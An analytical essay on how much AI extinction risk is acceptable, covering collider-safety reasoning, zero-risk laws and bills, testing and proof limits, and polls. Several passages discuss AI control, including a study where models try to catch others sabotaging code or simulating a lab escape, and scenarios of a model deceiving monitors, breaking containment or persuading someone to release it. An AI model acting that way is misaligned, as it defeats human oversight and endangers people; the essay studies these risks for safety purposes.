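Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but you think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and it would barely change if the report had said 10^-40 instead. On these assumptions, even Bethe's "simply impossible" would leave a risk of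 one in a million, a third of the limit Buck attributed to Compton.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked papers as closely as the top journals do. The argument from exploding stars has about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, and the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

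In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the cosmic-ray argument for collider safety was also flawed. It overlooked survivorship bias, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10^-12 per year.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. An arithmetic error in a bridge inspection means nobody has checked the bridge properly, but it doesn't make the bridge much more likely to fall. Jaffe and his co-authors likewise wrote of their own work that dangerous strangelets would be no more likely even if the evidence from cosmic rays failed. If someone thinks the chance of disaster after a flaw is one in a billion, instead of one in 1,000, they can keep the report's original figure.

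Ord and his co-authors replied that someone has to justify such a low number. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk that a case for safety is wrong, but can't eliminate it. Ord and his co-authors praise Giddings and Mangano for taking this approach. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. But Kent warns that theoretical and astronomical arguments often share assumptions, so one misunderstanding could undermine both.

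### A Compton constant for AI

In the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged AI companies to make a calculation like the one Buck described. They would calculate the "Compton constant", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper Tegmark co-wrote, defines as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." Extinction is only one way a loss of control could end, so the Compton constant could be far higher than the extinction risk.

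In the paper, Tegmark and his co-authors test one plan for keeping control, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to catch another cheating, lying or escaping, and estimated how often the plan would succeed against a model 400 points stronger on a rating scale like the one chess players use. Their estimates were 52% for judging debates (where guessing would succeed half the time), 14% for the party game Mafia, 10% for finding sabotage in computer code and 9% for a simulated escape from a laboratory.

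These results fall far short of measuring the Compton constant. The models were following instructions to act out an escape, and the estimates depend on extending trends to stronger models. Tegmark and his co-authors call the work "a first small step" and propose more realistic tests. They also note that the constant covers only one attempt at control. With a 10% chance of failure each year, the chance of losing control would reach 50% in about six and a half years.

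AI companies have nothing like the evidence from cosmic rays. That evidence depends on knowing roughly how often similar collisions have happened in nature and that no disaster followed. Astronomers see no sign that an alien superintelligence has dismantled a star, but for all they know, no superintelligence has ever existed. Earlier AI models are poor evidence about new ones, because companies build new models to do things the old ones couldn't. The Brookhaven reviewers could argue that physics was unlikely to change suddenly between RHIC's collisions and slightly different ones that physicists had already studied. Nobody has a theory of AI good enough to support the same argument about a model's abilities or goals.

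*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using expert judgment instead. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and people who can't avoid a decision have to work with rough estimates. The essay also says that the claimed risks from AI are "very far from tiny". Ord's correction matters little for estimates that high, since adding one in a million to 10% changes almost nothing.

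The correction would matter a great deal if a company announced that its superintelligence had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 1% chance that the company's argument was flawed, and a 10% chance of extinction if it was. The outsider should put the risk at about one in 1,000, ten times the limit Joseph Miller of PauseAI would accept for a new model. To lower that figure, the company would have to make its argument more reliable. Getting a smaller number from the same calculation wouldn't help. Kent's advice about independent experts applies here because Tegmark's proposal leaves the calculation to the companies that want to build superintelligence.

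## What would a zero-risk rule require developers to prove?

The best-known American law with a limit of zero is about food additives. In 1958 Congress required companies to show that new additives were safe. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a clause under which no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose, whatever its benefits.

Under the Delaney Clause, regulators who find that an additive causes cancer in rats must refuse it, however unlikely it is to cause cancer in people. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to permit two cosmetic dyes because it estimated their lifetime cancer risks at no more than one in nine million and one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the equivalent clause for colourings had no exception for trivial risks. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission for Red No.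 3 in food because the dye had caused tumours in male rats, through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans.

An additive that causes cancer stays legal under the clause if the tests miss it, so the clause doesn't guarantee zero risk. For other kinds of harm, the FDA requires only "reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that a substance is harmless, and it acknowledges in its regulations that complete certainty is impossible.

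The clause could increase total risk. It applied to some pesticide residues in processed food, so regulators had to reject new pesticides that were weak carcinogens while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones. The National Research Council called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987 and recommended allowing negligible risks. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause.

A literal copy of the clause for AI could ban a system only after it had caused human extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce the ban. Regulators would need a warning sign they could detect in advance, the way they use tumours in rats to warn of cancer in humans.

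### A ban on dangerous traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses such warning signs. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance, so a developer would have to know what others could turn its model into.

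The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions.

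As with the Delaney Clause, regulators wouldn't have to estimate a probability. A system with a listed trait would be illegal even if its chance of causing extinction were one in a trillion. The list is also very broad. It includes deceiving humans, so it would cover a program that bluffs at poker, which few people would consider an extinction risk.

Reason magazine objects that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. That is a weak objection to a rule about extinction, because waiting for the harm would defeat the purpose. The magazine's stronger objection is that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing models if, as the sponsors wrote in their press release, today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar, however, has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI.

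The permanent ban wouldn't require developers to prove that their systems were safe. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, so prosecutors would presumably have to prove that a system had a forbidden trait and that the developer had at least been reckless. The rest of the bill puts the burden on developers of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on those systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. After that, a company would need a charter, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model publicly.

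The sponsors want those rules to "ensure safe and secure development". They don't define "safe", so the department would have to decide how much risk a chartered company could take. Casar rejects leaving that decision to the industry, saying voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

Not everyone who supports the bill wants a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

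### Guarantees, consensus and limits on computing power

PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that would allow training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed". An international agency would approve large training runs, and would allow developers to release a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The guarantee has to come before training, when there is no finished model to test, so a developer could base it only on theory or evidence from weaker systems. PauseAI also warns that testing models isn't enough on its own.

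The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "broad scientific consensus" on safety and for public support. A survey could show whether scientists agree, but they would need evidence of safety before they could reasonably agree, and the statement leaves them to decide what kind of evidence to require.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones. The halt would last until development could proceed without risks such as extinction. Read literally, this condition allows no risk of extinction, although Yudkowsky and Soares accept justified risks.

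During the halt, governments would have to verify only how much computing power companies had used, which they could do by tracking chips. This is far easier than predicting what a model will do, but computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. PauseAI expects that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let someone train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, so it wants governments to consider limiting both.

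The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, would let development continue by default. Countries would agree in advance to halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. Government safety institutes would audit the largest models and could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable. Regulators would need evidence of danger before stopping a developer, so a danger the audits missed would not trigger a halt.

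Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wants the risk reduced "to an acceptable level", has suggested in interviews a limit of around one in 100 million per year. He compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators require very low accident rates, and argues for a stricter limit because extinction is so much worse than a meltdown. In a population of eight billion, one in 100 million per year means 80 expected deaths a year, and the total risk of extinction over a century is about one in a million. That limit is about 5,000 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for AI, if their 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100.

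### What Congress is considering

The main proposals before Congress in late 2026 would let officials approve or block AI models without requiring developers to prove zero risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

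These differences matter most when the evidence is unclear. If the regulator can't decide, a model stays off the market when the law requires approval, but the developer can release it when the law only lets the regulator block models.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, one of the traits on the Sanders–Casar list. But officials would be free to choose the limit, and most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

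Another draft explicitly accepts some risk. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill defines. Mitigation leaves some risk in place, and an acceptable level of mitigation is less than the maximum possible.

The table compares what someone would have to show under each standard.

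| Standard | What someone has to show | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | That an additive causes cancer, in order to ban it | Tumours in laboratory animals |
| Sanders–Casar permanent ban | That a system is superintelligent or has a listed trait, in order to punish its developer | Tests of what the system can do |
| PauseAI | That safety "can be guaranteed" before training | A proof, if one is possible |
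| Statement on Superintelligence | That scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Surveys or votes, once scientists have grounds to agree |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | That no training run exceeds the limit | Records of chips and how companies use them |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | That AI is close to escaping control, in order to halt training | Audits and tests of models |
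| SAFE AI Act | That a model meets government standards | Tests by government evaluators |
| Russell's limit | That extinction risk is below about one in 100 million per year | A detailed calculation based on a reliable theory of the system |

### Three million trials

Suppose a developer has to show that an AI system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it. If the chance were exactly one in a million, the system would get through *n* independent trials without a disaster with probability (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower, the developer needs so many trials that a perfect record would then have a probability of at most 5%:

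(1 − 0.000001)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is about 2,995,700 trials. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the limit. A single disaster during the trials would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. No number of trials is enough for a limit of zero.

The same calculation shows how large a cancer risk the animal tests used under the Delaney Clause can miss. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, a scientist can be 95% confident only that the chance of a tumour at that dose is below about 6%. Scientists partly make up for this by giving rats far larger doses than people eat, but AI developers can't give a model more access to the real world without exposing people to the danger.

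Developers can't test for extinction in this way, because nobody would survive a failed trial. They also couldn't build enough systems. If each model counted as one trial and a company released a new model every month, 3 million trials would take 250,000 years.

The millions of conversations that people have with a single model aren't independent trials of extinction risk, because all copies of the model could share the same flaw. A model might also behave well in every ordinary conversation and still cause a disaster the first time it had the means.

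Engineers usually deal with rare disasters by testing each step that could lead to one. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt an escape, its containment to fail and the people monitoring it to miss the escape. If these events are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance of all three is one in a million. A developer would need only 299 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that any one of these chances is below 1%, or about 900 trials for all three.

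This avoids more than 99.9% of the trials, but it works only if the failures are independent. A model that can break through its containment may also be able to deceive the people monitoring it. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the same ability defeats every safeguard, the total risk is at least one in 1,000, regardless of the separate test results. The trials can still find faults, but they can't show that the risk is as low as one in a million.

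### What a proof would cover

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, a proof can show that adding any two whole numbers in either order gives the same total, without testing every pair. Programmers can prove things about software in a similar way. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the main code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, did exactly what its specification required. They had to assume that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly.

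David Dalrymple and scientists including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark proposed a similar approach for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI will keep to the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so "guaranteed safe" doesn't have to mean zero risk.

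Applying this approach to extinction would be extremely hard. The world model would have to cover every route by which an AI could kill everyone, including how people would respond to its arguments and how an engineered virus would spread. The specification would have to rule out extinction without ruling out ordinary useful work. If the scientists overlooked a route, the AI could still kill everyone even if the proof contained no errors.

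A proof therefore still leaves the risk that its assumptions are wrong. Checking the calculation again wouldn't reveal a mistaken assumption, and the same is true of the safety arguments for particle colliders.

Proofs of narrower claims are more realistic. Engineers might prove that a chip won't run a program without a valid licence, or that a test computer can send data only through one monitored connection, provided the hardware matches their description of it. Such proofs would make some disasters less likely, but a model could still persuade someone who reads its answers to let it out.

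### Never prove it, never build it

PauseAI concedes that the alignment problem may have no solution, and says that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". Stop AI (2025) sets no such condition. In a press release for a protest outside OpenAI's office, the group placed the "burden of proof regarding absolute safety" on developers because extinction is irreversible. It argued that nobody should ever build an AI smarter than all of humanity, because no experiment could show that it would stay safe forever.

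The group is right that no experiment can show that AI will be safe forever, since no experiment lasts forever. But no experiment can show that about a vaccine, dam or bridge either. The group's conclusion follows only if developers must prove absolute safety, and the irreversibility of extinction doesn't justify that requirement by itself. One of the group's organisers has suggested the weaker requirement of a sound guarantee that the long-term risk is below some tiny threshold.

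Stop AI also says a mathematical proof is impossible because nobody could accurately model how a machine that rewrites itself would affect the world over time. Rice's theorem, a related result in computer science, shows that no single method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. But programmers can prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed with a proof in mind, as they did with seL4. The theorem therefore doesn't show that safe superintelligence is impossible, though it does suggest that developers are unlikely to find a proof for a system they built without planning for one.

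The press release also misstates the evidence for a high risk. It says that 2,778 AI researchers estimated a 19% chance that building smarter-than-human AI causes human extinction. The 19% is the average of 661 answers to a question that also counted permanent disempowerment.

### From no proof to 99%

In October 2024, Stop AI went further and put the chance that such AI causes human extinction above 99%, arguing that nobody can prove it won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction. That doesn't follow, because a risk that nobody can prove is zero could still be tiny. You can't prove that a fair coin won't land heads a hundred times in a row, yet the chance is less than one in 10^30.

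The organiser's longer argument is better. Complex machines fail now and then, and an AI that ran its own factories would no longer need people to keep it going. Its parts would vary slightly as it copied and replaced them, and the variants best at surviving and multiplying would spread. Over time, they would create temperatures and chemical conditions that suit machines but kill people, and no control system could correct every such change.

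A critic replied that semiconductor factories have failures too, but people and automatic systems notice and fix them before they build up and kill everyone. The organiser answered that factories depend on human workers and suppliers, so a factory that killed too many of them would have to close. A fully self-sufficient AI wouldn't face that pressure.

That is a real difference, but it removes only one safeguard. Designers could still try to make the AI correct copying errors or shut down variants that threatened people. To be 99% sure of extinction, you would have to be almost certain that every such attempt would fail. Someone less sure could still consider the risk far too high to accept.

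The 99% figure also lacks a time span, as do other arguments from repeated risk. Stop AI doesn't need such a high figure, because its demand for absolute safety would forbid the machine even at 1%. Several people who shared the group's concern about extinction warned that the claim would make it easy to dismiss.

### Can anyone show that AI is safe before building it?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence. He argued that scientists can't agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built and studied it. A ban that lasts until they agree would therefore either never end or force governments to authorise a project to build what they had banned. Whoever ran that project might then have a monopoly on an extremely powerful technology.

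Max Tegmark, who debated Ball on the subject, compares AI with medicines. A drug company has to convince regulators that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, and the government doesn't have to prove that it is harmful. The comparison is good evidence that the burden of proof can fall on developers. But drug companies make a drug and test it on volunteers before they apply to sell it, so the comparison supports approval before release more than approval before building. It also depends on containing any harm during testing, because a drug that goes wrong in a trial harms only the volunteers.

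Scientists can sometimes predict how a system will behave by testing smaller versions of it. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a chain reaction. They measured how neutrons multiplied in each and predicted how large a pile would have to be to sustain one. They could rely on that prediction because they understood how neutron behaviour changed with the size of the pile. AI researchers can also study weaker models, but they have no comparable theory of how a model's goals change as it becomes more capable.

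Regulators could also ask for evidence in stages. A company might have to justify its plans before training, pass tests before its own staff used the model, and pass stricter tests before the public could use it. PauseAI's treaty and the Sanders–Casar rules for advanced AI both include approval at more than one stage. This answers part of Ball's objection, because developers would gather evidence as they went. But the model could become dangerous during training, before anyone had tested it, so regulators would have to accept some risk at each stage.

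A supporter of a permanent ban can accept Ball's point, because if the only way to find out whether a machine will kill everyone is to switch it on, that is a reason to leave it off. Ball's objection is more of a problem for people who describe the ban as temporary. They need to say what evidence would end it, and no evidence will be enough if they demand proof of zero risk.

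## How much extinction risk would the public accept?

Most people want AI companies to slow down, and in an Australian survey about half would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for enormous benefits. These answers suggest that the public would accept only a low risk, but they don't show that most people insist on zero risk. How low the risk would have to be is unclear, because pollsters have hardly ever asked people for the highest probability of extinction they would accept.

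Risk analysts have long thought the public should help decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the idea to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests public consultations as one way to do this.

Most surveys don't measure how much extinction risk people would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters on how likely and how harmful 18 kinds of AI disaster would be, and on whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue at the same speed or accelerate. A voter who thinks a disaster is 5% likely and wants AI to slow down might accept a 1% risk or none.

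### More people fear extinction than want a pause

The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. This combined figure doesn't separate people who saw no risk from those who saw a very small one. That distinction matters most for zero tolerance, since someone who accepts no risk would object to a very small one.

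Public First also asked people to choose between two views. Forty-eight percent said AI is already "good enough" and companies should pause its development to reduce the risks, while 31% said development should continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits.

Since 63% of the sample saw at least a moderate risk and only 48% chose a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. The gap was similar among Trump and Harris voters. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% wanted a pause; among Kamala Harris's voters, the figures were 70% and 58%. Some of those who saw this risk but didn't choose a pause may have thought that a pause would only help China. The others were willing to live with a risk they considered moderate or worse.

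Choosing the pause doesn't imply zero tolerance for extinction risk either. The pause's stated aim was to reduce the risks, and a person could agree that AI is good enough because they worry about their job or see no use for a better chatbot.

In a CBS News poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Slower development still carries some risk, so people who prefer it to a stop are not demanding zero risk. Some of the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll may also have preferred a slowdown to either of the two options offered.

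AI researchers seem to lean the same way. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That majority includes people who would be content with a slowdown, so very few of them could want a complete halt.

People can expect extinction without treating it as urgent. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction did not name AI among their top two issues.

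It is hard to believe that these voters all think extinction is likely and still care more about grocery prices. Some may have said it was likely without much thought, and others may believe that no politician can do anything about it. Either way, people's estimates of extinction risk are weak evidence of what they would give up to avoid it. The issue's low ranking also affects how much influence the public has. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that officials and powerful organisations mostly settle policy on issues that rank low with voters.

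### Changing the question

Support for a halt depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI until there are safety rules and to ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The proposal goes further than the pause in Politico's poll, but its support was about 20 percentage points higher. The polls sampled different groups, likely voters and all adults, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Politico's poll paired the alternative to a pause with an argument about AI's benefits, while a pause "until there are rules" sounds temporary and sensible.

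Majorities also say AI is moving too fast. The figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). *Taking control* (2023) reports that when the AI Policy Institute asked Americans in 2023 whether to slow AI down or speed it up, 82% chose slowing down and 8% speeding up. Someone who would accept a 5% risk of extinction and someone who would accept none could give the same answer to any of these questions.

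A poll that leaves out a moderate option can produce a large majority for a strict one. The Australian foundation Minderoo (2026) found that respondents most often preferred a balanced approach to AI regulation that keeps people safe and allows innovation. When they had to choose between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict rules. Question order probably also matters, because people who have just considered whether AI could destroy humanity may be more willing to support a pause than people who have just heard about new medicines.

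Some pollsters have used words that sound like a demand for zero risk. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. But respondents could ask for a guarantee without having to give anything up. We would learn more by asking the same voters whether they would give up those systems if engineers could promise only that the switch would work 99.99% of the time.

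The same problem affects the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which a polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. At least about a third of the sample must therefore have supported both. Those people presumably expected development to resume after the pause, so they probably didn't have absolute proof in mind.

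### As safe as flying

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which questioned 933 Australians in 2025, comes closest of any survey to measuring tolerance. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

This demand is for a very low risk, not zero. About 150 people a year die on commercial flights, and Noetel puts the chance of dying on any one flight at one in 30 million. Noetel compares those odds with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a much longer period than a flight. The claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier makes more sense as a comparison of deaths per year, because 4,000 times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year. That is about five full Dreamliners a day, the image that opens the article.

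"As safe as aviation" has no single meaning for extinction, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The table applies several safety figures to extinction, assuming a world population of eight billion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the hourly aviation limit for a catastrophic fault and the two British nuclear limits on a member of the public's risk of death.

| Safety figure | How the table applies it to AI | Extinction risk per year | Expected deaths per year |
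|---|---|---|---|
| 150 deaths a year on commercial flights | The same number of expected deaths | 1 in 53 million | 150 |
| 1 in 30 million per flight | Each new model is a flight, with one a month | 1 in 2.5 million | 3,200 |
| 1 in a million per nuclear plant per year, "broadly acceptable" below this | All AI counts as one plant | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | One system runs all year | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
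| 1 in 10,000 per nuclear plant per year, "unacceptable" above this | All AI counts as one plant | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |

The loosest of these limits is more than 5,000 times the strictest, which is close to Stuart Russell's suggestion of one in 100 million per year. If we spread the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate evenly over the years to 2100, the annual risk from AI would exceed every limit in the table except the last.

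People may want a stricter limit for extinction than for plane crashes. But the Australians were asked about AI systems in general, and some may have been thinking of self-driving cars or medical software.

### One per cent for twenty more years

SARA also found that half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. This only partly supports Olle Häggström's suspicion that ordinary people would refuse such a gamble even for a life of 1,000 years, because the reward was smaller and about half the sample did not refuse. Still, those who refused were far more cautious than the average person in Nick Bostrom's simplest model, for whom 20 extra years would be worth a 33% risk of extinction.

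Anyone who refuses every risk of catastrophe must also refuse a 1% risk, so if the answers to this question were sincere, at most about half the sample could have zero tolerance. The true share could be much smaller, because people who would accept a risk of one in 200 or one in a million, but no higher, would also have refused 1%.

Some people may have refused mainly because they doubted that the risk would be only 1%, or that the promised benefits would arrive, rather than because they considered a 1% risk too high. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

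The answers are also hard to reconcile. If 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as flying and only half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, at least four in ten wanted airline-level safety but did not refuse a risk thousands of times greater. They may have changed their minds when offered something in return, as people do when they take a dangerous job for higher pay, or they may not have noticed how far apart the two standards are.

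Of the Australians surveyed, 80% favoured delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. At today's death rate, about 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. In Bostrom's simplest model, where superintelligence would let survivors live for about 1,400 years, that loss outweighs a 4.5-point reduction in the risk of extinction. The respondents apparently didn't value early access to AI so highly, although they weren't told that it would let them live that long.

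The 80% shows that people cared about reducing the risk even when some of it would remain, but not that they would accept the remaining 0.5%. A person with zero tolerance could support the delay as better than nothing.

Even fewer polls ask directly about thresholds. The Effective Altruism Forum poll did, but it had too few respondents to show what the public thinks.

### Why a small number is hard to ask about

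People's answers about tiny probabilities can change enormously with the form of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about one in 15 million when they filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

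That experiment measured beliefs, but a question about tolerance would probably have the same weakness. Few people asked to type a percentage will think of 0.00001. They may enter 1% because it looks like the smallest reasonable answer, or 0% because they mean "hardly any". A median threshold of 1% in a survey might therefore reflect only a preference for whole numbers. A reply in the forum discussion *Australians are concerned about AI risks* suggests that most people, including the person who wrote it, are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%.

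Asking people to choose a range instead of entering a number can also affect their answers. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose from ranges such as 40% to 60%, whereas the AI researchers had entered their own numbers. The survey's organisers list this as one of several possible reasons the audience gave much higher estimates.

A better poll would ask people to suppose that the risk is known, and would specify the period and what they stand to gain. It could give the expected deaths at each level of risk, starting at one in 100 (80 million deaths) and working down through one in 10,000 (800,000) and one in a million (8,000) to one in a trillion (less than a hundredth of one death). Half the sample could see the levels in reverse order, to check whether the first number people see affects their answers.
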